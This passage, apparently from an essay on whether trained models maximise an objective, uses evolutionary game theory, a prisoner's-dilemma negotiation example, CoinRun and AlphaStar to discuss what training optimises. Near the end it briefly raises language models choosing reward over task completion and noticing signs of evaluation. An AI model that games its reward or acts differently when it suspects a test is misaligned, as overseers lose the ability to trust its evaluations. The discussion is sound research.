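
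A model that is best in its own surroundings need not score well there. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, divides the change in fitness from an old type to a new one into two parts. In the notation for training, this is

J(θ′; E(θ′)) − J(θ; E(θ)) = s(θ′|θ) + [J(θ′; E(θ′)) − J(θ′; E(θ))].

The part in brackets is the effect of the new surroundings on the variant, and this effect can cancel or outweigh a positive invasion score. In a long-running experiment with bacteria, the evolved strains outnumbered their ancestors when the two grew together, but produced fewer cells than the ancestors when each grew alone.

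The same can happen to two negotiating models that train against each other. Suppose each scores 3 if both give way and 1 if both hold out. If only one holds out, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each model scores more by holding out, whatever the other does, so both learn to hold out and each scores 1. Neither could then score higher against its opponent, although both would score higher if both gave way. Okasha and Paternotte use such games to show that individuals can each maximise their own fitness while average fitness stays below its maximum.

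Some endpoints aren't maxima even in their own surroundings. In this example, which isn't from the literature, a model has one parameter θ, and a variant's score depends on its distance from the point 2θ. The table shows what happens around θ = 0 when training rewards variants for being close to 2θ and when it rewards them for being far from it.

| Score of variant θ′ | Is 0 the best reply to itself? | Does training in small steps reach 0? |
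|---|---|---|
| −(θ′ − 2θ)² | Yes | No, it moves away |
| (θ′ − 2θ)² | No, it is the worst | Yes |

In the first case, a model at exactly 0 can't be beaten, but a model at 0.1 does better by moving towards 0.2, which takes it further from 0. Gyllenberg and colleagues therefore treat an unbeatable type as a predicted outcome only if evolution from nearby types leads towards it. In the second case, a model at 1 moves away from 2 and therefore towards 0, where every variant outscores it. Birch notes that biologists expect a population at such a point to split into two types that evolve apart. A training run with a single model can't split, so it stays at the worst available point. A trainer would see a slope of zero there and conclude that training had succeeded.

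Even if a model maximises its score against its final opponent, we may not be able to predict how it plays. In rock, paper, scissors, an equal mixture of the three moves is a best reply to itself, but so is every other strategy, because they all score zero on average against it.

### Whether the objective has to be fixed

The argument for reserving "maximises" for fixed objectives is that only they let us compare models beyond the situation we have already seen. If training ranks all models by ψ, we can predict which of two new models it would select, and what will happen if the trainer freezes half the parameters. The ecologists insisted on the "any constraint" clause for this reason. If the objective may depend on the model, "maximises" can lose its meaning, because we can describe surroundings in which almost any behaviour would be best.

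The opposing argument is that describing a system by its goal helps people predict what it will do. Someone about to play AlphaStar can predict a lot from knowing that it plays to win, but nothing useful from knowing that some function of the league's parameters rose during training. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) defends talk of purpose in biology on the same grounds, that it produces predictions experiments can test. A fixed quantity can also be a poor guide to behaviour, as the agents that ran past the coin showed.

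The objection that maximising language becomes empty has force when researchers pick the objective after seeing the behaviour, but it is much weaker when they name the objective first and then test it where it conflicts with the alternatives. For CoinRun, moving the coin was enough. For AlphaStar, one could look for positions in which its usual opening moves would lose and see whether it abandons them. For language models, the deciding test would be a free choice between finishing a task and receiving the reward for it, with nothing to make the model suspect a test. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because capable models are often alert to signs of evaluation.
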